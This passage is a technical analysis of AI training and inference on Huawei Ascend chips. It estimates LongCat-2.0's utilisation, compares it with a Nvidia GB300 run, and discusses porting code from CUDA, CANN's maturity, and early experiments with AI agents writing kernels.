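Meituan has not named the chip. In its English technical post, quoted in eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, the company refers only to "AI ASICs", meaning chips designed for one kind of work, and never calls them Chinese. Elsewhere it has spoken of "domestic computing clusters". Shen found a stronger clue in a WeChat post, where Meituan said it had used HCCL, Huawei's communication library. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces the widely reported figure of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs to Chinese media reports and guesswork by developers.

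According to the technical post, each device had much less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. Tech Buzz China infers that the chips were 910Bs or something similar, with 64 gigabytes, because a 910C has 128. But they may have been 910Cs, since each 910C contains two processors, and the T-Rex engineers, who used 910Cs, worked with devices of 64 gigabytes each. If Meituan counted processors instead of whole chips, its remark would fit a 910C, and its 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 910Cs. Each half of a 910C has the same rated speed as a 910B, so the arithmetic below would change only if Meituan meant 50,000 complete 910Cs.

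The total work follows from the published size of the model and its training data:

**6 × 48 billion active weights × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations**

This is slightly less than Pangu Ultra needed, because LongCat-2.0 uses only 3 per cent of its weights for each token, although it has twelve times as many in total.

Calculating how efficiently the cluster did this work also requires the chip time. *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's model card, gives "millions of accelerator-hours". A few million would be too few, since a 910B running continuously at its full rated speed would need 7.4 million hours. Tech Buzz China estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 41 million hours, and considers this consistent with Meituan's own account. If the total was in the millions of accelerator-days, taken to mean at least two million, then the product of MFU and productive time was at most about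 16 per cent, because two million days of chip time at 376 trillion operations per second could deliver 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The result depends on both assumptions. It is 18 per cent with Tech Buzz China's figure of 1.7 million days. If each accelerator was a complete 910C, with twice the rated speed, the limit drops to 8 per cent.

*训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day in steady operation, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the chip time. On 50,000 chips, that is 67 trillion operations per second each, or about 18 per cent of a 910B's peak. At that pace, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, or 1.75 million accelerator-days, and a few days of stoppages would bring the total close to two million. The same report puts the data at over 30 trillion tokens, not 35, which would lower the 16 per cent limit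 to 13 but leave the daily throughput unchanged.

This also changes the estimate of how much time LongCat's run lost to failures. Tech Buzz China's base case uses an MFU of 30 per cent, taken from Huawei's Pangu work, and its 1.7 million days imply that the run was advancing only about 60 per cent of the time. But the Pangu figure is closer to 15 per cent under the rule that Tech Buzz China uses to count LongCat's operations. If LongCat's MFU was about 18 per cent in steady operation, its chips were slow while running and lost much less time to failures than the base case suggests.

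Meituan reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes. It says it divided the work among chips in six different ways and that arranging the network in groups of up to 48 machines raised throughput by about 30 per cent. According to 杨, daily failures fell by more than 70 per cent and MFU improved 1.5 times, while the English post claims a throughput gain of over 35 per cent against a naive version. These claims are hard to use because Meituan has not published its MFU, the length of the run, the failure rate or the time lost in restarts. The same relative gains are possible for a cluster that began at 12 per cent MFU or one that began at 25 per cent.

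### A comparable run on Nvidia chips

A recent training run on Nvidia's best hardware did not do much better than 16 or 18 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the American AI company Reflection, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, 23.4 billion of them active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 GB300 chips. MFU was 21 per cent in steady operation and 18 per cent averaged over all the steps that ran. The average is lower because the cluster took a while to regain full speed after each restart.

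Productive time was 77 per cent of the 21.9 days. The rest went on failures, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Dividing the job's total operations by the rated capacity over those 21.9 days gives about 13 per cent. This is the figure to compare with LongCat's limit of 16 per cent, since both include lost time.

Reflection reports its failures in unusual detail. The job stopped and recovered 103 times, or once every 4.7 hours when it had the cluster to itself. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart lost roughly an hour in total. Nineteen times, the job crashed again before its speed had recovered. After a set of fixes, productive time rose to 92 per cent for the last fifth of the training steps.

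Meituan's claims look more impressive against those numbers. At Reflection's failure rate per chip, a job on 50,000 chips would stop about every 35 minutes, and hour-long restarts would leave it almost no time to train. Meituan's chips must have failed less often, or its software must have recovered faster or kept going without the broken machines. 杨 mentions automatic recovery and the ability to add or remove chips during a run, which would help. The company already had some experience from an earlier model, for which the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48 per cent availability. However, the report does not name the chips, and a job can count as available while it repeats lost work.

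This depends on Meituan having accurately reported its tokens and chips, which nobody outside the company can check. If it did, reliability at scale is a smaller obstacle for Chinese clusters than one would expect from their younger software.

### Why MFU compares poorly across chips

A fast chip is harder to keep busy than a slow one, so these figures do not show that Chinese and American software are equally good. Suppose a training step takes eight seconds of arithmetic and two seconds of waiting for the network, so the chip is busy 80 per cent of the time. A chip six times as fast on the same network would finish the arithmetic in 1.3 seconds but still wait two seconds for the network. It would be busy only 40 per cent of the time but would complete three times as many steps in the same period.

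Reflection rates Nvidia's GB300 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, six times the 910B's rate. Its links between racks carry 400 gigabits per second, only twice as much as the links between servers in Huawei's Pangu Ultra cluster. To be fully used, the GB300 therefore has to do three times as much arithmetic as the 910B for each byte it sends over those links. Nvidia makes up for some of this by joining 72 chips in a rack with much faster connections, and Reflection kept the heaviest traffic inside the racks.

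If the software were equally good, the slower chip should therefore have the higher MFU. LongCat's roughly similar share of peak is mild evidence that something on the Chinese side was worse. The cause could have been the software, the network or the size of LongCat's cluster, which was eight times as large as Reflection's.

The model's architecture affects MFU at least as much. Huawei's MFU was 52 per cent on its dense Pangu model and 30 per cent on its mixture-of-experts one, in the same year and on similar hardware. A mixture-of-experts model sends tokens back and forth between chips and breaks large multiplications into smaller ones, both of which leave arithmetic units idle. It can still be the better choice, because it needs far less arithmetic for a given number of weights. A country that trained only dense models would have a higher MFU but might well get worse models from the same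 chips.

Text length has a similar effect. In later stages of Beam's training, Reflection's MFU was 13.7 per cent with passages of about 32,000 tokens and 7.7 per cent with passages of about 512,000. Part of that fall occurs because Reflection doesn't count the arithmetic that attention does in comparing tokens. This arithmetic was about 2 per cent of the total in ordinary pre-training but is a much larger share when the texts are long.

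The choice of number format alone can change the figure by a factor of two. Beam's training used mostly 16-bit numbers, and Reflection divides by the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek trains in FP8, and a recent Nvidia chip's 8-bit peak is at least twice its 16-bit peak. A developer can therefore report either 20 or 10 per cent for the same number of tokens per second, depending on which peak it divides by.

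The table counts six operations per active weight for all three mixture-of-experts runs and covers only the time when training was advancing. The figures for the two Chinese runs use an assumed rated speed of 376 trillion operations per second.

| Run | Chips | Published MFU | Share of 16-bit peak on the common rule | Arithmetic per chip (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% | 15% | 57 |
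| LongCat-2.0 | reportedly 50,000, type unnamed | none | 18% | 67 |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 21% | 473 |

The last column is the most useful because it needs no assumption about rated speed. In steady operation, a GB300 did about seven times as much model arithmetic as one of LongCat's accelerators. The ratio is about five if lost time is included and LongCat's run is taken as two million accelerator-days. The rated speeds differ by a factor of six, so a count based on peak throughput would have predicted the results of these two runs quite well. But a single American run is limited evidence. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, and companies with more experience of Nvidia clusters may waste less.

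### Which part of DeepSeek V4's training used Ascend

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said that it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reports disagree about whether Ascend chips were also used to train it. Tech Buzz China cites a Reuters report that they were used for part of the training, and notes that Huawei has not specified which stage. Shen writes that V4-Pro, the larger version, used Chinese chips only for inference.

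China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* makes the strongest claim, quoting Huawei engineers who said that the training side "could not have happened without the Ascend 950 supernode", a large group of chips with fast links. This is hard to believe of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, because the 950 is a 2026 chip and DeepSeek must have started pre-training well before April.

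Post-training is a more plausible reading. In modern reinforcement learning, most of the time goes to generating answers, which another program scores, and only a small part goes to updating the model's weights. The hardware demands are therefore close to those of inference, which suits Ascend better. Tech Buzz China concludes that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could handle much of its post-training, but finds nothing to establish that V4's pre-training ran on them. It adds that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

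Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Huawei and several research institutions in Shenzhen post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs after DeepSeek had published the model. This project was separate from DeepSeek's own training of V4, so it is not evidence of how DeepSeek did that training.

The evidence on inference is much firmer. According to China AI Dispatch, SemiAnalysis traced V4 running on an Ascend 950 and found that DeepSeek had designed part of the model's architecture with Ascend inference in mind. As with Pangu, both the model and the software were adapted to the chip, so V4 may perform better on Ascend than a model designed for Nvidia would.

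### DeepSeek's live service

In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial traffic on the Ascend 950. In figures DeepSeek published from two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second.

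These are good speeds. A person reads a few words per second, and the model writes more than twenty times as fast. The speeds also show that Huawei's kernels, DeepSeek's scheduler and the links between chips can work together under real demand, which is better than the stronger complaints about Ascend software would suggest.

The figures are much less useful for estimating usable compute, because most of the 98,000 input tokens came from a cache. Processing them all from scratch in 277 milliseconds would require about 350,000 tokens per second for one request. When a coding agent resends a long conversation with a few lines added, the system reuses its earlier work and processes only the new part. A short wait for the first token may therefore reflect a well-designed cache more than fast chips.

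DeepSeek also left out the number of chips, so the speed per user could come from efficient chips or from putting few users on each one. The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so outsiders with access to both kinds of chip could now run the same model with the same serving software and compare tokens per chip. That would be far better evidence than the estimates analysts use now.

### How many Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's

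The best-known of those estimates comes from a leaked transcript of a July 2026 session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. According to Tech Buzz China, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, a ratio of four to one. Liang plans computing capacity as part of the job and presumably had a reason for choosing that ratio, but the remark doesn't make clear which chips and which jobs it covers.

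By rated 16-bit speed alone, 16,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips match 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, a ratio of about three to one. For the newer 950 series, the ratio is between 4.5 and 5.1 to one, because Huawei designed it for shorter number formats and it has less 16-bit throughput than the 910C. Liang mentioned the 950 series, so the four-to-one ratio is slightly more favorable to Huawei than the rated speeds suggest.

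For inference, Tech Buzz China finds that one GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips. It bases this range partly on comparing the measured output of a GB300 rack with the calculated output of an Ascend fleet. The rack processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. The fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips would process an adjusted 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or about 190 to 300 million per chip. In a separate model of complete systems, a GB300 does 2.9 to 3.3 times the work of a 950DT, Huawei's chip for decode.

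Memory explains most of the difference between this and the rated speeds. A GB300 has about five times the arithmetic throughput of a 950DT but only about twice the memory bandwidth. Its advantage is therefore closer to two in decode, which memory limits, and closer to five in prefill, which arithmetic limits. The ratio for a whole service depends on how an Ascend chip divides its time between the two:

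**ratio = 1 / (share of time limited by memory ÷ 2 + share limited by arithmetic ÷ 5)**

The ratio is 2.9 if memory limits half of the time and 3.3 if it limits only a third. Real services have other delays, but this simple calculation reproduces the modelled range without assuming a large software penalty. It also suggests that heavy caching should help Huawei's chips in particular, because it removes much of the prompt reading. Electricity use may not be much of a handicap either. Tech Buzz China estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT.

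For training, the same analysis puts a GB300 at eight to ten times a 910C or 950DT. Training relies on large multiplications, so Huawei's memory helps little, and the 950DT starts from the full fivefold gap in rated speed. Communication delays and failures widen that gap. For it to reach eight to ten times, an Ascend cluster would have to lose so much time that the fraction of its rated speed it achieves is only half to five-eighths of the fraction an Nvidia cluster achieves.

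The actual runs only weakly support so large an extra loss. LongCat delivered 16 to 18 per cent of peak under the assumptions above, and Beam 13 to 21 per cent. Tech Buzz China also seems to overstate Nvidia's performance. It estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, in around five days. Each chip would need to average about 1,100 trillion operations per second, nearly four times what Reflection's chips averaged over their whole run. At Reflection's rate, the job would take 19 days. Training in 8-bit numbers might account for a factor of two in the difference.

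For pre-training, the measured figures suggest that about five to seven 910B-class processors match one GB300, which is close to what the ratings predict. The ratio could still be eight to ten for a lab that gets much more out of its Nvidia chips than Reflection did, but such labs publish little. Applying the training ratio to all of a country's chips would undervalue those used to answer users' requests, for which three to five is the better estimate.

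## The record of moving code from Nvidia to Chinese chips

The ratios between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's apply only to software that already runs well on both. Most Chinese labs wrote their training code for Nvidia, and the new chips produce little while engineers adapt it. Adapting code for popular models has become much easier since 2024, mainly because DeepSeek and Huawei did a large part of the work and published it. A lab with an unusual model may still need half a year to adapt its code.

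### What engineers have to change

A model written in ordinary PyTorch may need only small edits to run on another chip. Most of the work is in the software layers below PyTorch. Leading labs write their own CUDA kernels for the most important operations, and these do not run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so engineers have to find an equivalent in Huawei's library or write one. According to *CANN Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for AI-written Ascend kernels, the programmer has to control where data sits in the chip's several levels of memory and how large each tile of data is. The programmer also has to control how work passes between the cube cores, which multiply matrices, and the vector cores, which do most of the other arithmetic.

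Attention, for example, needs both kinds of core. The cube cores calculate how well a block of tokens matches the earlier ones, the vector cores turn these scores into weights, and the cube cores use the weights to combine information from the earlier tokens. Suppose each block takes the cube cores two microseconds and the vector cores one. A simple kernel that finishes one block before starting the next leaves the cube cores idle a third of the time. A better kernel gives the cube cores part of the next block while the vector cores work on the current one, so the cube cores hardly ever wait. Fast Nvidia kernels also overlap work this way, but the schedule depends on the chip's memory sizes and how its cores exchange data, so the programmer has to work it out again for Ascend.

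It is also hard to check that a new kernel gives the right answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Good kernels keep running totals in a longer format, which makes such differences much smaller but does not remove them. Engineers can't demand identical results, so they set a tolerance, compare the two chips' results layer by layer, and then train on both for a while to see whether the model's error falls at the same rate. A bug's effect can be small enough to pass the early checks but still spoil the model weeks later.

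Training code also has to exchange data through Huawei's HCCL library instead of Nvidia's NCCL. The two libraries have different commands, run at different speeds for a given task and handle faults differently, as the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) explains in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*. A mistake in adapting one shared operation can ruin an entire training run without producing an error message.

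Some bugs appear only in large clusters. If a timing fault occurs once in a million chip-hours, a team testing on eight chips would wait about 14 years to see it, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would hit it about every four days. The team has to look for the cause on the full cluster, which is very expensive, or find a way to trigger the fault on a small one.

### Ways to carry code across

Some Chinese chipmakers make their programming model resemble CUDA, in which a programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs thousands of threads at once on different data. Moore Threads' MUSA platform and MetaX's MXMACA follow this model, and Hygon's DTK is based on AMD's ROCm, which imitates CUDA. Developers can keep the logic of their kernels and much of the code. They lose the parts that made the kernels fast on Nvidia hardware, because recent Nvidia chips do most of their matrix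 arithmetic with special instructions that other chips lack. Without good substitutes, a kernel may give correct answers at a small fraction of the chip's rated speed.

Moore Threads' Musify, like AMD's HIPIFY, automates some of the rewriting by replacing Nvidia's function names in CUDA source code with those of its own platform. This works well for routine commands, such as reserving memory or launching a kernel. It doesn't help with closed Nvidia libraries that have no counterpart or with code written in Nvidia's low-level instructions, and it doesn't choose new tile sizes. Engineers save a good deal of typing but still have to do most of the tuning.

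For years, Huawei's Ascend chips applied each instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits regular arithmetic but is awkward when each item needs different treatment. The Ascend 950 adds support for CUDA-style threads, which should help with operations such as sparse attention that ran poorly on the older 910C. CUDA programs still do not run on the 950 unchanged, because they need a compiler for its instructions and replacements for Nvidia's libraries.

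Most developers never write a kernel, so they depend on the PyTorch back end, the code that connects the framework to a chip. Huawei's back end, torch_npu, plugs in through PrivateUse1, PyTorch's interface for outside chips. Code written in standard PyTorch carries over, but its speed depends on Huawei's kernels for each operation. The loss of speed can be large. *SLAI T-Rex* describes starting from a published Ascend recipe that ran at about a third of the speed its engineers later reached. A senior software engineer quoted by McMahon also complained of mismatched versions and trouble with third-party extensions.

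Serving software needs back ends too. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to the open-source engine vLLM. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, maintains its own modified copy of vLLM. Keeping a plug-in compatible with new versions of vLLM usually takes modest work, but Cambricon's engineers have to merge each new version into their copy.

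Engineers can also write kernels in a language that works on many chips, such as Triton, which OpenAI developed. The programmer describes the calculation for one tile of data, and a compiler handles data movement and divides the work among threads. Triton kernels are much shorter than CUDA ones, but their speed depends on the compiler, and 雷峰网 considers Triton's support for non-Nvidia chips weak. FlagOS, a Chinese open-source software stack, still relies on Triton for its kernel library.

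TileLang, which began at Peking University and which DeepSeek then made ready for production, leaves more decisions to the programmer. The programmer specifies which level of memory holds each tile, how to split the work among cores, and how many stages of fetching and computing should overlap. The compiler then writes the instructions for the chip. A matrix multiplication that takes more than 500 lines of CUDA takes just over 30 in TileLang, according to 雷峰网, and TileLang matches Nvidia's library on the H100 in the project's own benchmarks. TileLang supports Nvidia chips most fully. It also officially supports the Ascend 950, and separate projects adapt it to chips from MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon.

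Engineers still have to tune TileLang code for each chip, because a tile size that is ideal on an H100 may not fit in another chip's fast memory. 雷峰网 exaggerates when it advertises TileLang as a way to run one set of code on every chip. Shan and Patel link to the separate Ascend repositories that DeepSeek keeps for its matrix multiplication and communication libraries.

### Early ports and the failed R2 run

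In 2024 and early 2025, moving code to Ascend often required Huawei engineers on site. Huawei placed engineers at Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to rewrite and tune CUDA training code, according to Financial Times reporting that McMahon cites. One developer complained in June 2024 that any public model needed deep optimization by Huawei, a slow process, before it would run on the company's platform. By contrast, SemiAnalysis needed little help when it tested Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training, and Nvidia assigned it a single engineer. Nvidia had supported its own first users much as Huawei did, so needing this much help is normal for a young platform. Still, relying on Huawei's engineers limited how many customers could switch at once.

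In *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, a 2025 Financial Times report, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company estimated that switching to Huawei would disrupt AI development for about three months. According to the report, most companies planned to keep training on the Nvidia chips they had and use local chips for inference. This made sense because inference is much easier to port.

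According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, the authorities reportedly persuaded DeepSeek to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend 910-series chips, but DeepSeek ran into unstable performance and slow connections between chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI writes that they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

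DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascends does not prove that CANN was inadequate, though people often cite it as proof. Slow connections are largely a hardware problem, and unstable performance can come from hardware or software. Outsiders can't separate the two causes without failure rates or MFU figures. Huawei's own team also trained two large Pangu models on thousands of Ascends in 2025, so the chips could evidently support long runs. However, Huawei had chosen a design for the larger model that suited the chip, while DeepSeek had developed its software on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's attempt is good evidence that porting was hard in 2025, even for a lab with excellent low-level programmers.

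In September 2025, Taipei Times (2025) cited a report in The Information that DeepSeek was still using Huawei chips to train some models, but used Nvidia chips for its largest and most powerful ones.

### Open CANN and DeepSeek V4

Huawei finished opening CANN's source code in December 2025. Outside engineers can now read Huawei's kernels, borrow techniques from them and fix bugs without waiting for Huawei's staff, though a company still needs someone who understands the code. Nvidia attracted developers without opening CUDA, so openness probably matters less than good libraries and many users.

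The release of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 was a more demanding test of the platform. Hours later, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950PR and 950DT had "day zero" adaptation to the model, according to Chow and Chen of the South China Morning Post. China AI Dispatch contrasts this with V3, which only CUDA fully supported on its first day. SemiAnalysis writes, a little more cautiously, that Huawei described and demonstrated launch-day performance in its documentation.

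A model can have launch-day support on a chip even if the port took months. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article about the release of DeepSeek's V4, reports that investors believed DeepSeek had delayed the model by almost three months to rework its inference code for Huawei's chips. AMD's slow start with V4 lasted only about a month, so Huawei's advantage may have come largely from early access to the model. AI Proem adds that most other Chinese labs can't spend that long on Huawei's hardware.

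### The 50 per cent figure

By the summer of 2026, many leading Chinese labs were still training on Nvidia chips. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, practitioners said their most advanced training largely depended on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware, which they used through partners abroad. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) count the engineering time spent on domestic chips as another burden of China's compute shortage. Zhipu had trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, but Triolo expected Moonshot to keep its main pre-training on Nvidia as long as it could get thousands of Blackwell chips. He cited CUDA's maturity, its record in large training runs, Nvidia's faster chips and the productivity of Moonshot's researchers.

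On 10 August 2026 the South China Morning Post published a report on why Chinese labs still trained their best models on Nvidia chips. Its most quoted figure is one researcher's estimate that moving established work to Huawei's Ascend chips adds at least 50 per cent to a project's time and expense, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). The estimate does not mean that Ascend chips run at half or two-thirds of their potential speed. It is also unrelated to the 50 per cent in an earlier report by the newspaper, which was a quota for domestic chips in publicly funded data centres, as described by Zafar in *NVIDIA’s GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*.

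The August report also gave estimates for particular kinds of model. Porting an open model such as DeepSeek's might take a few developers about one extra month, because they can build on code that others have already adapted. A difficult port could take roughly ten engineers more than six months. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*, a summary from a Mexican university, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of a difficult port and groups it with closed models, although Moonshot released K3's weights. This is probably because published weights are enough to serve a model, but porting its training also requires the lab's private training code.

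Salaries are a small part of the expense of moving code to Chinese chips. 雷峰网 cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for $2.56 billion, or about $16,000 each. At $200,000 a year each, ten engineers would cost $1 million for six months, the price of about 60 chips. The delay matters far more, because a model that is competitive in January may no longer be by July. A lab may also be unable to find ten suitable engineers at a reasonable salary.

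A low MFU slows every training run, but a lab does not have to repeat all the work of porting each time, because it can reuse much of the code. Suppose it trains three models that would each take four months on Nvidia chips. If the first takes six months on Ascend and the others take four, the total time rises by 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if all three take six months. The true figure is probably between the two, since *CANN Bench* notes that every new model family brings new forms of attention and new ways of routing tokens, which engineers have to adapt to Ascend.

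### DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

DeepSeek removed some of this recurring work on 30 September 2026, when it released a version of TileLang for Ascend and five libraries. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reports that each of the libraries has a counterpart DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, and DeepEP handles communication among many devices. FlashMLA performs sparse attention, DeepSelect selects the data an operation needs, and TileKernels covers routine vector arithmetic and memory operations.

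DeepSeek wrote most of the kernels for V4's training in TileLang and says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This is a much stronger claim than Huawei's April announcement of support for inference. A lab that uses DeepSeek's architecture can therefore start from working code for many of the hardest operations.

The claims about speed are less informative. DeepSeek says its libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, with a lot of help from Huawei's engineers. The libraries may be slow in other tests, and fast kernels do not guarantee that a job on 10,000 chips will keep running for a month. Owners of older Ascend 910s may benefit less, because TileLang's official support is for the 950.

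DeepSeek presents a simple, general and fast programming language as the first step towards an independent Chinese software ecosystem, in a statement 龙 quotes in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. But TileLang does not replace Huawei's platform, CANN. Uko (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* that the new tools build on CANN. A fault in CANN's compiler or drivers therefore still affects everyone who uses the tools.

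### How many people can do the work

Chipmakers' developer counts are a poor guide to how many people can port a model. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia counted 5.9 million developers using CUDA and its other software tools. People cite a figure of about 87,000 for CANN, which would make Nvidia's total nearly 70 times as large. But a person can count as a developer after calling a library from Python a few times, and few people in either total could write a fast attention kernel.

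Writing a kernel requires knowledge of the model's mathematics, the chip's memory and the timing of its instructions. It is normal for an experienced engineer to spend several weeks tuning a single thousand-line kernel, according to 雷峰网. Large communities matter more for everyday debugging. In 2025 McMahon found sporadic posts and little public debugging on Huawei's developer forums, while Nvidia's were busy. TileLang's repository had 7,600 stars and 1,992 code changes by September 2026, but adding a star takes one click, and the same few people may have made many of the changes.

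Shared code lets a few experts serve many users. Once DeepSeek publishes a good attention kernel for the 950, a hospital or bank doesn't need a kernel engineer to run a DeepSeek model on that chip. In December, DeepSeek also released the Ascend serving code it uses in production. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, describes the code as a set of tested engineering solutions that spare other companies a slow and costly adaptation.

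Labs whose models differ from DeepSeek's save less by using its kernels. MiniMax's new M4, for example, uses a form of sparse attention that computes with only about 0.2 per cent of the data, according to Chi and Xu, and DeepSeek's kernels may not suit it. Labs with few kernel engineers therefore have a reason to copy DeepSeek's architecture. Doing so would make porting easier but might discourage them from trying better designs. AI-written kernels could ease the shortage of engineers.

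### The cost of incompatible platforms

China's kernel engineers also divide their time among several platforms. Tom's Hardware reports that when DeepSeek released its experimental model V3.2-Exp in 2025, teams at Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon each prepared their own software for it. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame also sell AI chips. Each company must maintain its own low-level libraries, and a bug fix for one often doesn't help the others.

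The cost of this duplication depends on the number of kernels K, the number of platforms P, and the weeks w that an engineer needs to write a kernel from scratch:

**separate work = K × P × w**

If engineers can write each kernel once in a shared language and then spend t weeks tuning it for each platform, the total becomes:

**shared work = K × (w + P × t)**

In an invented example, a developer needs 200 kernels on six platforms, and each kernel takes four weeks to write and one week to tune for each platform. Writing every kernel separately for each platform would take 4,800 engineer-weeks, compared with 2,000 for writing each one once in a shared language such as TileLang or Triton and then tuning it for each platform. The saving disappears if tuning takes nearly as long as writing, so the quality of the shared language's compiler matters a lot.

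FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the most ambitious attempt at such sharing. It connects 35 chips from 21 companies, and developers can adapt new models to 12 of them within a day, according to Chi and Xu. That is impressive if the models also run fast, but the article gives no speeds. A model can produce correct text on its first day while using only a few per cent of the chip's capacity, as V4 did on AMD's hardware.

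Fragmentation also makes a national chip count less useful for estimating the largest model a country can train. It is harder to train one model on two clusters of 10,000 chips from different companies than on one cluster of 20,000 identical chips. Engineers would have to link different communication libraries, reconcile small numerical differences and keep the faster chips from sitting idle while the slower ones finish. This hardly matters for inference, since each cluster can serve its own users.

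### Whether CANN is mature

Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that CANN "remains years behind CUDA". Shan and Patel, of SemiAnalysis, wrote on 21 October that Huawei's ecosystem is "already mature and well developed". They based these judgements on quite different facts.

Epoch AI points to the failed R2 run, the feedback Nvidia gets from the leading AI companies, and the fact that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. None of this measures CANN's present speed, and the R2 run is old and used older chips. Meituan has since trained LongCat-2.0 on a large domestic cluster, probably of Ascends. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion weights, entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to media reports that Chi and Xu cite. China Telecom and Huawei had to adapt the model's design to the chip's relatively weak vector cores, and they used Huawei's framework,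 MindSpore. The run therefore shows that CANN can support serious training, but is weak evidence of how easily a lab could move its existing PyTorch code.

Shan and Patel base their view on the newest chip and its most capable customer. They tested Huawei's 950PR, examined DeepSeek's compiler, kernels and communication code for Ascend, and profiled V4.1 Flash. They write that neither company could have done this alone, because Huawei has no leading AI lab and DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. The ecosystem depends so heavily on one customer that it is mature only in a rather narrow sense.

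DeepSeek's production figures support their view for inference, with caveats. 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026) reports that a rival chip, generally believed to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, earned about 2.7 times as much per hour as a 950DT on V4.1 Flash. Those Nvidia chips have about twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and between four and five times its 8-bit throughput, so a ratio of 2.7 makes a large software penalty unlikely. But the rival also gave each user 239 tokens per second, against 138 on the 950DT. If DeepSeek had slowed the rival to the same speed, each chip could have served more users, and the ratio would have been higher.

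Shan and Patel are therefore probably right about a company that serves DeepSeek's models on the Ascend 950. Epoch AI's description is probably more accurate for a lab that wants to train a new architecture on older 910s without Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek itself seems to be somewhere in between. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called training on domestic chips one of the company's biggest bets, but 雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek's large order of 950DTs is mainly for inference and that its training still depends mostly on Nvidia. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move their main pre-training only when the 950 is proven to sustain high utilisation and reliability, or when relying on Nvidia becomes too risky.

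## Experiments with software written by AI

Chinese chipmakers and labs have too few kernel engineers, so several teams have tried using AI coding agents for the work. In mid-2025 the best models almost never wrote a working kernel for Huawei's Ascend chips in one attempt. By October 2026 a Huawei agent was passing nearly every case in a demanding test, and other agents had made small training jobs on Ascend 8 to 33 per cent faster. AI can therefore make up for some of the shortage, but it also speeds up Nvidia's software. No agent in these experiments built the software for a leading model's full training run.

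### How a kernel-writing agent works

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. To write a kernel, it needs a description of the operation and a trusted version, usually in PyTorch, that gives the right answers. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent writes or changes the code.
2. The agent compiles the code. If this fails, it reads the error message and tries again.
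3. A test program runs the kernel on sample inputs and compares the results with the trusted version's, allowing for small rounding differences.
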